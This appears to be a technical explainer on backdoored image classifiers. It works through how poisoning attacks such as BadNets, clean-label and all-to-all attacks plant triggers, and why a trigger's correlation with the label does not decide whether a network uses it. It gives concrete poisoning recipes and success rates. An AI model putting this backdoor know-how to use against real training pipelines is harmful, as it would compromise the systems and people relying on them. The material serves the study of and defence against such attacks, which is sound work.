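# Useful and Non-Useful Features in Backdoored Image Classifiers: How Removal Tests Work and What They Show About Trigger Correlation

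## Backdoored image classifiers and the features they learn

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits from 0 to 9 or the types of road sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. Someone who can alter part of this training data can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan. The trained network then classifies ordinary images correctly, but outputs a class the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture.

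Backdoors are primarily a security problem, but they are also useful to people who study what networks learn. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which properties of the images a network responds to. A trigger is a property that someone deliberately added to known images with known labels, so researchers can check their answers against it. A property can correlate with the label in the training data without the trained network responding to it, and the network can also respond to a property that doesn't correlate with the label.

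### From pixels to a class

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel comes to 3,072 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score for every class. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to sₘ into probabilities that add up to 1:

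pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ))

With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here the first. The scores hold more information than the prediction, since a change to the image can shift them a lot without changing the predicted class.

Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the total loss over the training images. The loss for an image measures how far the network's probabilities are from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.17 if the label is the first class and about 3.2 if it is the third. Training does not check whether a label is true. If a picture of a horse is labelled "aeroplane", the loss falls when the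 network gives "aeroplane" a higher probability for that picture, so training adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

### BadNets and the terms of the field

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, credits BadNets with the first backdoor attack on image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts from the fact that many users pay someone else to train their networks. Such a user would normally check the delivered network on images held back for testing and accept it if it was accurate enough. The attacker therefore needs a network that passes this test and misbehaves only on images with the trigger.

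Gu and colleagues first experimented with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network that reached 99.5 percent accuracy without tampering. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so the trigger would never appear by accident. They then added the bright pixel to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels and put them in the training set. In the single-target attack, they labelled copies of one digit as another, for instance a 1 as a 5, and they tested all 90 such pairs. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the untampered network, and in some runs it fell slightly. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09 percent of the time.

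A second set of experiments used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the untampered network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. The yellow squares in the training images had all been added by software, so the network had learned something more general than a set of memorised pictures.

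The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to images containing the trigger. The poison fraction is the share of training images the attacker has altered. BadNets is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an image and changes its label to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels unchanged, so a person inspecting the data finds no mislabelled images. The poison fraction in a clean-label attack therefore can't exceed the target class's share of the training set, which is 10 percent when there are ten equal classes.

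Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the rate as a probability over the whole test set, including the target class. Under that definition, a good network that ignored the trigger would still score close to 10 percent on a test set with ten equal classes, because it would classify the target-class images correctly.

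### Attacks since BadNets

Triggers now take many forms besides a bright pixel. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues sorts them into local patches, faint patterns blended over the whole image, natural objects such as glasses, and transformations such as slight warping. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every image. Reese and colleagues also describe attacks in which the attacker selects training images that already contain, say, a red car, and changes only their labels. An attacker with access to the trained network can instead edit its weights directly, though poisoning the training data remains the most common method in the literature. According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a known backdoor without harming the network's normal performance is an unsolved problem.

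*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poison fraction than other backdoor attacks and still succeed less often. *Checkerboard* (2026) narrows that gap with a clean-label attack that is highly effective at low poison fractions. The attack computes its trigger from a fixed formula and requires no access to the training data.

Tests of backdoor defences have changed more slowly than the attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73 percent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. BadNets was still one of the two most frequently tested attacks, and the most common poison fractions were 1 and 5 percent. A patch trigger on CIFAR-10 at a 1 percent poison fraction is therefore a typical case. It is useful as an example,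 but it does not provide a good basis for claims about large, realistic image collections.

### The trigger as a feature

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function from images to real numbers. This is much broader than the everyday sense of a feature as something a person could point to in a picture, such as an ear or a wheel. How furry an image looks is a feature if some rule turns furriness into a number. Average brightness is also a feature, and so is a function that gives 1 when the sum of all pixel values is even and 0 when it is odd, although no one would expect that function to help tell cats from lorries.

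"The trigger is present" fits this definition because it can be written as a function that gives 1 for an image with the trigger and 0 for an image without it. Gu and colleagues already wrote their trigger this way. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, went further and treated the trigger as one feature among the others in the data, with the same formal status as "contains cat ears".

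One of their experiments serves as a running example. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000 each. Khaddaj and colleagues picked 1 percent of the images (500) at random, put a small red square in each and changed the label to "class 0", which is aeroplanes. About 50 of the 500 were already aeroplanes, since the selection ignored class, so their labels stayed the same. The other 450 or so, which included birds, frogs and ships, were mislabelled. The altered images replaced the originals (BadNets added them to the originals instead), so the total stayed at 50,000. Class 0 grew to about 5,450 images and each of the other nine shrank to about 4,950.

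Early in training, a frog with a red square and the label "class 0" produces a large loss, because everything else in the picture resembles images labelled "frog". The network could lower that loss by memorising the picture, but it would have to memorise each of the 450 mislabelled images separately. A weight change that raises the class 0 score whenever a red square is present lowers the loss on all 450 together and barely raises it on the 49,500 images without a square. This change creates a backdoor that also works on new images. Of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, 9,000 belong to classes other than 0. The attack success rate is the share of those 9,000 that the network classifies as class 0 after the square is added.

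### Predicting the label and affecting the output

We can ask whether the red square, or any other feature, predicts the label in the data and, separately, whether the trained network's output depends on it.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label on average over a stated distribution of images and labels, and non-useful otherwise. Whether a feature is useful therefore depends only on the data and can be determined before any network is trained. It can also change with the distribution. A red square pasted into random pictures from the original CIFAR-10 data would be uncorrelated with class 0, but an attacker creates a correlation by relabelling those pictures as class 0. Whether a feature is used depends on the particular trained network. Here, a network uses a feature if its output changes when the feature is removed and everything else is kept as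 similar as possible.

There is a reasonable argument that the two answers should agree. Ilyas and colleagues study a simplified classifier that adds up weighted features, and they point out that training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not a person would find it meaningful. If this always held for real networks, measuring correlation in the data would answer both questions.

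Khaddaj and colleagues report attack success rates for eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, which show how badly a backdoored classifier can fail. These attacks used small dark patches and similar patterns instead of the red square. In some of the clean-label attacks, the attacker also distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, to make its ordinary content harder to classify.

| Attack | Poison fraction | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
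|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 87% | 87.9% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 87% | 96.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 86% | 50.5% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 86% | 99.2% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 1.5% | 87% | 15.7% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 5% | 87% | 58.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images | 5% | 87% | 26.1% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images | 10% | 87% | 50.6% |

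In all eight cases, every altered image carried the target label. The trigger therefore predicts the label about equally well in each of the three attacks at a poison fraction of 1.5 percent, but the success rate ranges from 15.7 to 87.9 percent. The comparison is rough because the triggers differed and only the dirty-label runs used an extra step that randomly varies the training images. A low success rate also does not prove that the network does not use the trigger, since the trigger may raise the target label's score without making it the highest. Even so, differences this large are hard to explain if correlation alone determines what a network uses.

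The likely reason is that responding to the trigger would reduce the loss very little. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that without false labels, the attacker cannot force the network to take account of the trigger. An aeroplane with a trigger and the label "aeroplane" is easy to classify from its wings, and once the network does that, the loss on the image is already small. Distorting the image makes the wings less useful for classification, which fits the higher success rate at 5 percent in the table.

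A backdoor attack also depends on how easily the network can detect the trigger. Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored networks with different trigger sizes, positions, colours and poison fractions, and found that trigger size influenced the attack more than the poison fraction did. Enlarging the trigger on the same images with the same labels does not change its correlation with those labels.

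A network can also learn to use a trigger that, by itself, barely correlates with the label. In the all-to-all attack, a variant of BadNets, Gu and colleagues labelled every triggered digit as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. Triggered images then occur under all ten labels in roughly the usual proportions, so knowing only that an image has the trigger hardly helps in guessing its label. The network nevertheless gave the shifted label on more than 99 percent of triggered test images. It had learned to use the trigger in combination with the digit's shape, which is the only way the trigger predicts the label.

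## How to measure whether a feature is useful

The usefulness of a feature is an average over the data. Ilyas and colleagues define it for problems with two classes. Each image x has a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a feature f turns the image into a number f(x). The feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ (rho) greater than 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E is the expectation, or average, over images and labels drawn from a stated distribution. For a fixed training set, it is the plain average over all the images. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so the average is high if the feature tends to be high for the +1 class and low for the −1 class. This average is the largest ρ that satisfies the condition, so it measures how useful the feature is.

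The definition assumes that f is standardised, or shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by 100 would make it look 100 times as useful. A feature that gave 5 for every image would also look useful whenever one class was larger than the other.

If the average is negative, the feature still helps, because −f is useful. Only features with an average of 0 are non-useful. The average is rarely exactly 0 on real data, and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) treats features with ρ close to 0 as not useful. Neither paper's definition sets a minimum ρ for usefulness.

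For a standardised feature, E[y · f(x)] equals the correlation between feature and label multiplied by the standard deviation of y. That standard deviation is 1 when the two classes are the same size, so E[y · f(x)] equals the correlation in that case and is smaller when the class sizes differ. The same measure works for data with more than two classes if it is applied to one class at a time, with y = +1 for that class and −1 for all the others.

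### The red square in numbers

The poisoned CIFAR-10 training set with the red square divides up as follows.

| | Labelled class 0 | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| No red square | 4,950 | 44,550 | 49,500 |
| Total | 5,450 | 44,550 | 50,000 |

The feature is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. After standardisation, it is (1 − 0.01) / 0.0995 ≈ 9.95 for images with the square and −0.01 / 0.0995 ≈ −0.10 for the rest.

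Images with the square make up 1 percent of the data and all have y = +1, so they contribute 0.01 × 9.95 ≈ 0.10 to the average. Among images without it, 10 percent have y = +1 and 90 percent have y = −1, so their average label is −0.8. They contribute 0.99 × (−0.10) × (−0.8) ≈ 0.08. The sum, E[y · f(x)], is about 0.18. The standard deviation of y is about 0.62, since only 10.9 percent of the images are labelled class 0. Dividing 0.18 by 0.62 gives a correlation of about 0.29.

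The correlation is this low, even though every image with the square is labelled class 0, because 99 percent of the images have no square and the correlation is calculated over all of them. The absence of the square does little to predict the label, since 4,950 of the 5,450 images in class 0 lack it. A correlation of 1 would require the square to be in every image labelled class 0 and in no others.

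A less reliable feature can have a higher correlation if it is more common. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of 4,800 dog pictures and 20 percent of 4,800 cat pictures. One in five pictures with the watermark shows a cat, yet the correlation between the watermark and "dog" is 0.6, about twice that of the red square. This is because the watermark is on half of all the pictures, so its absence is as informative as its presence. A description of a rare trigger is therefore better if it gives two percentages alongside the correlation: 100 percent of images with the red square are labelled class 0, compared with 10 percent of those without it.

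### The label and the prediction

In the definition, y is the label in the data, not the trained network's prediction. A feature can correlate with one without correlating with the other.

Suppose someone adds the red square to a random half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing the labels. The square's correlation with the label "class 0" is then about 0. If a backdoored network classifies every image with the square as class 0 and all the others correctly, it predicts class 0 for all 5,000 images with the square and about 500 of the 5,000 without it, so the square's correlation with the prediction is about 0.90. On the poisoned training data, the square has a correlation of 0.29 with the label, but it would have almost none with the predictions of a network that ignored it and classified by content alone.

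A feature's correlation with the prediction also doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger changes nearly every answer but barely correlates with any predicted class, because the shifted answers are spread over all ten digits. Conversely, a network that recognised cows by their shape alone would predict "cow" more often for pictures with grass, because cows often stand on it.

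*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) calls a feature useful if changing its value changes the model's output for at least one input. This definition does not depend on labels and is close to what this report means by "used".

### Four combinations

Since a feature may be useful or not and a network may use it or not, there are four possible cases.

| | The network uses the feature | The network does not use the feature |
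|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | A watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, which the network treats as a sign of a dog | Grass in pictures of cows and camels, if the network responds only to the animal's shape |
| **Not useful** | The trigger in the all-to-all attack, which is about equally common under every label but shifts the network's answer | Whether the sum of all pixel values is even |

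Clark and colleagues scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 0.5. Networks trained on the 80/20 data scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same proportions, but 0.79 on test pictures where half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark. The networks had evidently relied on the watermark, so they ranked pictures less well when it no longer indicated a dog.

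Clark and colleagues also trained networks with the watermark on half of each class, so the watermark had zero correlation with the label. These networks scored about 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks. These scores could mean that the networks ignored the watermark, or that they detected it and corrected for how it altered the animal underneath.

Statisticians call a feature that helps in this corrective way a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity of interest and d is a disturbance. If d is independent of s, then x₂ alone contains no information about s. But x₁ − x₂ equals s, so the best model has to use x₂.

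*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that background lighting could play this role in photographs. The brightness of an animal's fur in a picture depends on both the fur and the light. The background shows how strong the light was, so it can help a network tell pale fur from dark fur even if pale and dark animals were photographed in the same range of lighting.

Grass belongs in the table only if the network ignores it, and many networks would use it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives a clearer example of a redundant feature, from outside image classification. It describes an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the original features but added no information about the response beyond theirs. The fitted model filtered the feature out during training, and it had no importance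 in a test that shuffled its values.

### Robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues needed a stricter version of usefulness to explain adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed so slightly that people notice nothing but a network misclassifies them. They call a feature γ-robustly useful, for some γ (gamma) greater than 0, if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is a change to the image, and the minimum is over all the changes an adversary is allowed to make. For each image and its label, the adversary picks the change that makes the feature most misleading. If the feature still correlates with the label on average, it is robust. A useful feature that fails this test for every γ ≥ 0 is non-robust.

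A feature's robustness therefore depends on what changes the adversary can make. If they can change each pixel only slightly, they cannot erase or imitate a bright red square, so a detector that tolerates small changes in colour remains useful. If they can repaint a small patch, they can remove the square from images labelled class 0 and add it to all the others, which lowers the average in the red-square example from 0.18 to about −8.9. An attacker who adds the square to a picture of a frog is repainting a small patch in this way.

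Ilyas and colleagues' main claim is that ordinary image collections contain many useful, non-robust features that people can't see, and that adversarial examples work by altering them. To test this, they picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. The images looked mislabelled to people. Their visible content had almost no correlation with the new labels, so only the imperceptible changes could predict those labels well. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3 percent of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

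In that experiment, the visible content could still have been somewhat correlated with the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran another version in which all images of one class received the same wrong label. Relying on the visible content would now help the network predict the training labels but would lead it to the wrong class on the original test images. The network still classified 43.7 percent of those test images correctly.

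*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. It calls them adversarial bugs. So when a small change to an image changes the output, the altered property may have had no correlation with the label.

### Goh's objection

A feature can be any function of the image, including a mixture of other features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that this complicates the robust version of the definition. He tested features that are weighted sums of pixel values on telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the basic patterns he extracted from the images was clearly both useful and non-robust, but he could construct such features in two ways.

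One way was to add up many non-robust features, each almost useless. Their weak signals accumulate if the features are sufficiently uncorrelated with each other. Goh considered this close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way was to mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

A made-up example shows why the mixture is a problem. Suppose r is a feature with usefulness 0.6 that the adversary can't change, and u is a feature with usefulness 0 that the adversary can shift by up to 2 standard deviations. If r and u are uncorrelated, the mixture 0.8r + 0.6u is already standardised, and its usefulness is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The adversary can reduce this by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, to −0.72. The definition therefore classes the mixture as a useful, non-robust feature, even though only r is correlated with the label and the adversary can only change u.

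In their reply to Goh's comment, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow such mixtures but argued that their experiments rule them out as an explanation. If the network had learned only such mixtures, the small changes in the fixed-rule experiment would have flipped the useless part and left the useful part unchanged. A network trained on those images would then have linked the useful part to the wrong class and failed on the original test images. But the network they trained on those images classified 43.7 percent of the original test images correctly.

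The reply is convincing evidence that genuinely predictive, non-robust features exist in CIFAR-10, but it provides no way to check whether a particular feature is a mixture. Goh described finding a concise definition that separates the two constructions as an open problem, and Ilyas and colleagues also called for a better definition. Plain usefulness has the same problem. Mixing the red-square detector with an unrelated feature in the proportions above gives a feature whose correlation with class 0 is about 0.23, all of it due to the square. Researchers can avoid this problem with a planted trigger because they know the pattern and can write a function that detects only that pattern.

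### Correlation through another feature

A feature can also be useful only because it tends to occur with another one. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) distinguish signal features, which can change the expected response when they alone change, from noise features, which can't. In one of their examples, two features take the values 0 and 1 and agree 80 percent of the time, and the response always equals the first feature. The second feature is therefore noise, but the average response is 0.2 when it is 0 and 0.8 when it is 1, and its correlation with the response is 0.6.

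Backgrounds in photographs behave like the second feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives the example of a collection in which 95 percent of cows stand on grass and 95 percent of camels on sand. If the classes are equally large and the remaining animals stand on the opposite background, grass has a correlation of 0.9 with "cow". This makes grass a very useful feature, even though changing the background does not change which animal is in the photograph.

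A useful feature can also look useless when measured alone. In another example from Fröhlich and colleagues, the second feature lowers the response by 3 whenever it is present, but it usually occurs together with the first, which raises the response by 5. The two effects cancel, so the average response is 1 whether the second feature is present or not. *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore argues that measuring features one at a time is insufficient. Such measures do have the advantage of never giving weight to a feature that is independent of the label.

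By design, the definition of usefulness doesn't depend on why a feature correlates with the label. To account for the reason, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) compares the training distribution with an ideal distribution that represents the task people want the model to learn. It calls a feature an artifact if the feature correlates with the label in the training distribution but not in the ideal one. The red square is an artifact because its correlation with class 0 comes only from the false labels.

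### Rare features

The definition refers to a distribution, but in practice people have a finite sample from it. A feature that occurs in only a few images can match a label by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, deal with this in language data, where the features are single words, and their test carries over to images. If a feature occurs n times, a share p̂ of those occurrences has a certain label, and the share expected by chance is p₀, they compute

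z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For the red square, p̂ is 1, p₀ is 0.1 and n is 500, so z is about 67. Even a value above 3 would be unusual for a single feature, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Features that occur in only a few images are harder to judge, especially when someone searches through many features. The probability that three random images all belong to class 0 is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Among 28,000 candidate features that each occur in three images, about 28 would occur only in class 0 by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words and divided their significance threshold of 0.01 by that number, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. By that standard, a feature that occurs only in class 0 would have to occur in at least seven images to count as more than chance.

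Networks, however, also learn from accidental patterns in their training sample. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels unchanged. They then measured the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the network's probability for that class by more than 0.1 (for data with ten classes). With a pattern of strong random noise, this share was significantly higher after one to three altered training images than after none, on all three image collections they tried. In CIFAR-10, a pattern that appears only in three of the 5,000 aeroplane images has a correlation of about 0.02 with "aeroplane". A network may therefore use a feature even when its correlation with the class is this small. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison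 backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, have since proved that under certain conditions a single altered training example is enough to plant a backdoor.

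## Why a backdoor trigger counts as a useful feature

A trigger is a useful feature of the poisoned data because the attacker has made it predict the label. Training lowers the loss on whatever labels the data contain, so the model can learn to predict class 0 from the red square just as it does from wings. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes the same process in a spam filter. An attacker adds an invisible watermark to typical spam, labels it "not spam" and puts it in the training data. The trained filter then lets through most spam that has the watermark.

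If every triggered image has the target label, the correlation depends on only two numbers. Let p be the share of all images that have the trigger and q the share that have the target label. Then

correlation = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

For the red square, p is 0.01 and q is 0.109, which gives a correlation of 0.29, as before. If the attacker alters 5 percent of the images instead of 1 percent, q rises to 0.145 and the correlation rises to 0.56.

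### The same trigger in other data

This correlation exists only in the poisoned data. The original test images contain no red squares, so the feature is 0 for all 10,000 of them, and a constant feature can't correlate with anything. Relying on the square also doesn't lower a network's accuracy on these images, because the square never appears in them. Two networks that classify ordinary images identically get the same score on the clean test set, however differently they respond to a red square.

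The correlation between the square and class 0 changes again when a tester adds squares to the test images. If the squares go on a random half of the images, as in the earlier example, the correlation is 0. To measure the attack success rate, the tester instead adds the square to the 9,000 images from other classes. If the tester leaves the 1,000 aeroplanes unchanged, the correlation is −1, and a network that classifies every image with a square as class 0 gets all 9,000 wrong.

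Manoj and Blum developed the idea of a trigger outside the ordinary data into a general condition for when a backdoor attack can succeed in problems with two classes. They consider triggers that leave the true class of an input unchanged, so a backdoor requires a classifier that agrees with the correct one on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer on triggered ones. They define the memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that it can label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. They proved that a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one for sets of triggered inputs. An attack counts as successful only if, among other things, some classifier in the family fits all the clean and poisoned training data without error.

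Linear classifiers show both outcomes. Suppose images have d pixels but ordinary images vary in only s independent directions. The weights on the other d − s directions don't affect how the classifier labels ordinary images, so an attacker can use those directions for triggers. One such direction is the corner pixel in the BadNets experiments, which was dark in every original digit. Now suppose ordinary inputs fill a solid region on both sides of the classifier's boundary, which has to pass through a fixed point. Any rotation of the boundary then misclassifies some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero.

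In the theorem, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the family of classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. Adding clean data does, however, lower the correlation between the trigger and the target label. With 500 triggered images in a training set of 5 million, a tenth of which have the target label, the correlation is only about 0.03. A flexible enough classifier can therefore learn a backdoor from a trigger that barely meets the definition of useful.

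### Correlation in four kinds of attack

The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack. The table compares it with three other ways of poisoning the same 50,000 images.

| Attack | Images with the square | Share of these labelled class 0 | Correlation with class 0 | Average loss that only the square can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 500 | 100% | 0.29 | 0.050 |
| Clean-label | 500 | 100% | 0.30 | 0 |
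| Dirty-label, plus 500 triggered images with correct labels | 1,000 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| All-to-all | 500 | 10% | 0 | 0.056 |

In the clean-label attack, the square is on 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes. Its correlation is slightly higher than in the dirty-label attack because class 0 contains no mislabelled pictures, which makes it a little smaller.

In the third attack, the attacker starts with the dirty-label attack and then adds the square to 500 more random pictures without changing their labels. This might make the mislabelled pictures harder to pick out. About 50 of the extra pictures are aeroplanes, which are class 0, so about 550 of the 1,000 pictures with a square are labelled class 0.

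The last column measures how much a network can reduce its loss by using the square, which the correlation leaves out. In the dirty-label attack, 50 of the 5,000 frog pictures are labelled class 0. A network that recognises the content of every picture perfectly but ignores the square can't tell which ones, so its best option is to give every frog picture a probability of 0.99 for "frog" and 0.01 for class 0. Its average loss on frogs is then about 0.056. The loss is the same for the other eight classes with mislabelled pictures and 0 for aeroplanes, so the average over all images is 0.050. A network that also used the square could reduce this average to 0.

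In the clean-label attack, the square has the highest correlation in the table, but it can't lower the loss any further because the content already determines every label. In the third attack, 50 of the 100 frogs with a square are labeled "frog" and the other 50 are labeled class 0. Even a network that uses the square can do no better than even odds on those pictures, so the square removes only part of the loss.

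The all-to-all attack is the reverse of the clean-label attack. The attacker adds the square to 50 pictures from each class and moves the labels of those pictures up by one, with class 9 becoming class 0. Each class loses 50 pictures and gains 50. Each label then covers 10 percent of the pictures with a square and 10 percent of those without, so the square has a correlation of 0 with every class. But a network that doesn't use the square gets all 500 of the changed labels wrong, and the avoidable loss is the largest in the table.

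The useful feature in this attack is the combination of the square and the image content. In the training set, 50 pictures show a frog and have a red square, and all of them are labelled "horse" because that is the next class after "frog". This combined feature has a correlation of about 0.09 with "horse", although neither a frog nor a red square alone suggests a horse.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoored model as switching between two tasks depending on whether the trigger is present. In the all-to-all attack, the model names the object's class when the trigger is absent and the next class in the list when it is present, so the answer depends on both the trigger and the image content. Because the two tasks conflict on triggered inputs, the paper concludes that the model can do both accurately only if these inputs are a small part of all possible inputs.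 The content also stops being useful by itself if the trigger is too common in the training data. In a problem with two equally sized classes, an attacker could add the trigger to half of each class and swap the labels of those images. Neither the trigger nor the content alone would then correlate with the label, but the two together would determine it exactly.

### Why equal correlation need not mean equal use

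Real networks don't recognise content perfectly, so even a clean-label trigger can lower the loss during training. Besides attack success rates, Khaddaj and colleagues report each network's accuracy after adding the trigger to every test image, which gives an idea of how large this effect is. A network unaffected by the trigger would keep its clean accuracy of about 87 percent. A perfect attack would reduce it to about 10 percent, because images that belong to the target class would still count as correct.

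At a stated poison fraction of 5 percent, accuracy on triggered images was 12.92 percent for a dirty-label attack, 71.68 percent for a plain clean-label attack, and 41.89 percent for a clean-label attack in which the attacker had first distorted the images to weaken their natural features. The three triggers did not all have the same correlation, because the 5 percent is evidently a share of all images for the dirty-label attack but a share of the target class for the clean-label attacks. Plots in the appendix show about 1,240 triggered images in random halves of the training data for the dirty-label attack and about 120 for the clean-label attacks, so the full training sets must have contained about 2,500 and 250.

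The next table uses the corrected numbers and assumes that the images in the dirty-label attacks were a random selection.

| Attack | Images with the trigger | Correlation with the target label | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 750 | 0.34 | 19.90% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 2,500 | 0.56 | 12.92% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 750 | 0.34 | 49.57% |
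| Dirty-label, second trigger | 2,500 | 0.56 | 10.67% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 75 | 0.12 | 75.58% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 250 | 0.21 | 41.89% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images | 250 | 0.21 | 71.68% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images | 500 | 0.30 | 52.08% |

The gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks is therefore partly a difference in correlation. The correlations also differ at the stated fraction of 1.5 percent, at about 0.34 for the dirty-label triggers and 0.12 for the clean-label one.

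The triggers may also differ between the dirty-label and clean-label attacks. The appendix shows a single black pixel, a 3-by-3-pixel black square and a three-part pattern, but not which of them the clean-label attacks used. Another difference is that the dirty-label runs used Cutout, an extra training step that hides a random patch of each image. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two kinds of attack is due to the labels.

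The two clean-label attacks with 250 images are easier to compare because they have the same correlation and training procedure. Distorting the images lowered accuracy on triggered images from 71.68 to 41.89 percent. If both attacks used the same trigger pattern, this is good evidence that natural features affect how much a network uses the trigger. The attack on 250 distorted images was also more effective than the one on 500 undistorted images, although its trigger had a lower correlation with the label.

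The two dirty-label attacks with 750 images differ only in the trigger, but accuracy on triggered images was 19.90 percent for the first and 49.57 percent for the second. What "equal correlation" means here depends on how we define the feature. In the three-part pattern, each training image has only one part, while each test image has all three. If the second trigger was this pattern, the feature "any of the parts is present" has a correlation of 0.34, but each individual part has a correlation of only about 0.20.

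Distorting the images makes a clean-label trigger less redundant. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which introduced the attack with distorted images, tracked the loss on these images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about the same as on clean images and often much lower. Without the trigger, it stayed high throughout training, so the network must have relied heavily on the trigger to classify them. The paper concludes that the network will associate the trigger with the label only if the natural features of the triggered images are hard to use.

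A trigger can correlate strongly with the target label and still rarely make the attack succeed, as an experiment in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows. The experiment used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 500 training images each, and added a trigger to 80 percent of the target class. The trigger was on 400 of the 50,000 images, all with the target label, so its correlation with that label was about 0.89. This is three times the correlation of the red square, yet the attack success rate was at most 2.16 percent in four combinations of trigger and network.

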